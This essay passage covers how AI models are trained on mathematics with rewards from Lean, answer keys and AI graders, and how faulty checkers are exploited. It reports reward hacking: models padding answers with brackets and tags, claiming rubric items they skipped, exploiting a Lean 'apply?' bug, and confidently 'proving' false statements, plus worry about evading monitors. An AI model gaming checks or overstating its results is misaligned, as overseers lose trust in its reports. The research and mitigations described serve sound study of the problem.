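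AI performance also depends on more than whether answers can be checked. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from MathArena, a platform that tests models on new mathematics problems. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, answered 74% of questions taken from recent research papers but could prove only 17% of a set of research statements in Lean, even though Lean's check is more reliable than the check on those answers. A single Lean proof in that test could require thousands of lines. By September, AI agents with far larger budgets had formalised all of Fermat's Last Theorem.

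The words "possible to solve" also matter. Anyone can quickly check a proposed factor of RSA-2048, but a model that never finds one earns no reward. Training needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

### Rewards from a proof checker

Google DeepMind trained its system AlphaProof using Lean to check its proofs. AlphaProof combines a language model with the learning algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. People had written too few Lean proofs for it to learn from, so DeepMind trained another model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the *Nature* paper about the system. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the statements by searching through possible steps. DeepMind then trained it on every proof that Lean accepted,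 which helped it with harder problems.

A mistranslated statement does little harm in this process, because AlphaProof can usually still prove or disprove it and learn from either result. The translation only has to be right when someone wants the answer to a particular question. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the problems by hand.

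Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while students have nine hours for all six. During the contest, AlphaProof also made up variations of the problems and trained on them until it found a full solution.

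### Rewards for the final answer

Comparing the model's final number with an answer key is easier and requires no formal statement. But the comparison doesn't show how the model reached the number. A model that tries a few small cases and guesses that the pattern continues gets the full reward if the guess is right.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and people with olympiad experience graded the results. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. The best models of the time were already doing about as well as top contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. On the olympiad problems, the models often claimed that a pattern in small cases held in general, without proving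 it.

The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was all even numbers, but then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that teaches models to end every solution with a single answer in a box.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported that their systems had achieved the first perfect AI scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

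### Rewards from an AI grader

Rewarding good prose proofs directly requires a grader that is practical to run many thousands of times. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They had noticed that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws, so they could not use such a model as the grader.

Experts first scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score. Its reward was

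1 − |predicted score − experts' score|.

This method had a loophole, because the grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it made up the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, and multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score. The second model's average quality score for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

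Next, they used the grader to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment made up the rest. A hopeless proof could earn up to 0.24 if the model rated it accurately, but nothing if the model rated it perfect. Training on final answers gives no such reward for honesty, because a wild guess has some chance of being right and "I don't know" has none.

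As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues ran the grader many times on each new proof and had AI models confirm any faults it reported. They used the results to train the grader further. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the model didn't get this score just by learning to fool its own grader. But it had a lot of computing time and could revise its proofs until they passed 64 separate gradings.

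Some AI models are poor graders. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the USAMO proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution. It gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while human graders had given them 0.9. A year later, MathArena's human reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47%. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66%.

The grader's speed also matters, because training has to wait for the scores. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes how to train a small model to write proofs, compared several graders and settings to find a combination that was both fast and close to human judgement.

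### What a faulty checker teaches

In training, the model learns to produce whatever answers the checker accepts. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the model gets the same reward for them as for right ones.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when this makes a model worse. Let p be the share of answers the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 70% during training, while q rises from 10% to 50%. The reward goes up, but the share of right answers falls from 45% to 35%.

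Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training records alone whether the answers a checker accepts are right. The checker could give exactly the same verdicts in two cases, one where every answer it accepts is right and one where some are wrong. Because training depends only on the verdicts, its records would look the same in both cases, and more verdicts from the same checker wouldn't help. Someone has to check at least some of the accepted answers in another way.

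This problem has occurred many times with AI graders. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to fill its answers to school maths problems with brackets and web-page tags. The grader, a small AI model, gave these answers higher and higher scores, although the model's real accuracy peaked early.

For open-ended questions, developers often give the grader a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly claimed to meet the rubric while leaving out the required derivation or explanation. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a grader that cost 20 times as much to run scored answers to research questions. Those scores rose, then fell 22 points from their peak, while the training score kept rising.

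Formal checking is much harder to fool, but it has been fooled. Versions of Lean before 4.20 had a bug that let a command called "apply?" report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* and other work trace an exploit of this bug to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found at least three of the model's supposed proofs that relied on it. The software around the kernel had treated the lack of an error message as a proof, though the kernel itself hadn't accepted anything false.

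A model might also find a bug in the kernel. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, the post that announced their bet, Max writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of these bugs by looking for them or discovered some because a model had exploited them in training. Max and Thomas worry that a model that has learned to get past both Lean and the systems monitoring it would also be good at deceiving people.

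### Which errors a model finds

A checker's average accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a model will learn to exploit it in training. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems with several AI graders, some of which accepted absurd answers. One grader was 97.9% accurate on an ordinary test, but accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of problems. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit this grader in all three runs. Another grader was only 93.3% accurate but accepted absurd answers less often, so the model exploited it in only one run out of three.

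A model can only learn a trick that it sometimes tries. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated how many rewards each trick would earn per training step at the start:

attempts per step × how often the model tries the trick × how often the grader accepts it.

If 1% of the 256 attempts at each step are "{" and the grader accepts 63% of those, this trick earns about 1.6 rewards per step. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the grader, the first trick to take hold was the one that earned the most per step by this calculation. Choosing the trick that the grader accepted most often would have been correct in only six of those runs.

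All 12 runs used hard problems. When nearly every honest attempt fails, a trick that the checker accepts may be the only success in its group of eight, in which case it scores 2.5 instead of 0.54.

Lyu and colleagues found that the model tried these tricks by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so they had to train it to use them first. Without this earlier training, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. But a model makes many more attempts in a longer run, and a capable one may look for weaknesses deliberately rather than find them by chance. The experiment therefore probably understates the risk for the strongest models.

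### Closing the loopholes

Blocking each trick as people discover it can lead the model to exploit a different one, as happened in all four runs where Lyu and colleagues tried it. In three of the four, they had calculated beforehand which trick the model would exploit, so developers could use the same calculation to decide what to fix before training starts.

Others try to make the grader harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* proposes ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training. In *OPD Before RL*, a revised grader had to ignore claims of success and quote the passage that met each requirement. The study of brackets and web-page tags limited the problem by steering training away from solutions where a small change to the model greatly changes its reward. With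 this method, a weaker grader gave results as good as a stronger grader did without it.

These methods can help without removing the limit that Moya and colleagues proved, because not all of them add new information about which answers are right. Audits add it by having someone check a sample of the accepted answers more carefully. Training then uses the results to make the errors less likely. In experiments that included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased right answers, but only if the correction was strong enough to outweigh the reward for errors. A panel of stronger AI models can check answers more cheaply. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three models from different companies and counts a requirement as met only if all three agree. Even this panel agrees with human experts only about as much as the experts agree with one another.

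The main precautions for Lean are simple. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using a corrected version, listing the axioms behind every proof, and applying the strictest checks in both training and the final test. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems counts a solution only if it passes comparator.

### Why length is not the obstacle

Whether developers can train a model on a task depends on how much computation each automatic check takes and how often the check rewards wrong answers that the model actually produces. A solution's length matters only because longer solutions take more computation to check.

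Checking a very long proof can take too much computing time for training. One check of the 200-terabyte proof took about 83,000 processor-hours, so 76,800 checks would take more than six billion. But developers can train a model on the intermediate theorems of a long proof instead of the whole proof. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, averages roughly 440 lines for each intermediate theorem. Lean can check these theorems one at a time, and a developer could reward a model for each one. By Wei's conditions, a proof that would take a person years to read is therefore much easier to train on than a one-page research plan.

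The fourth premise is therefore false for solutions with a reliable automatic check, even if nobody can read them. It is partly false for prose proofs, because AI graders are good enough to train a strong model, although they need monitoring. It could still be true of research plans and other work that we have no good way to score, unless training on checkable tasks also makes a model better at that work.

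### Does the skill carry over?

Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge" and to be much better at tasks that are easy to verify. MathArena's results from May 2026 fit this prediction. They include BrokenArXiv, a test in which a model is asked to prove a statement from a recent research paper that has been altered to make it false. A model succeeds if it points out that the statement is false or says it can't find a proof.

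| Model | Final answers | USAMO proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 98% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 95% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 74% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 47% | 5% |

Being good at final answers evidently doesn't guarantee being good at proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but much worse on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 was only four points behind GPT-5.4 on final answers but 48 points behind on proofs. The USAMO has only six problems, so small differences mean little, but 48 points is a large gap.

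The gap is even wider for false statements. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect proofs of true statements, but it also claimed to prove most of the false ones. One would expect this from training on problems that always have an answer, because giving up never earns a reward. It also makes the models less useful, since somebody has to check every proof they offer. GPT-5.5 did almost twice as well as its predecessor on the false statements, while its USAMO score rose by only three points. So the weakness can be reduced, but getting better at proofs doesn't seem to be what reduces it.

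Some evidence suggests that skills carry over within mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs using problems from olympiads and similar contests, mostly for school students, and it then did extremely well on the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Models have also become much better at writing proofs since 2025. But this may be because developers began rewarding good proofs directly, as Shao and colleagues did, and not because training on final answers eventually improved proofs too. OpenAI has not described GPT-5.5's training in enough detail to tell which.

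Evidence from outside mathematics is less encouraging. In the TASTE study, strength at other tasks did not make models good judges of research proposals. The AI agents that reduced faults in small models did better, since their best methods also worked on a hidden test. But this transfer was modest, because the hidden test was just another measure of the same fault.
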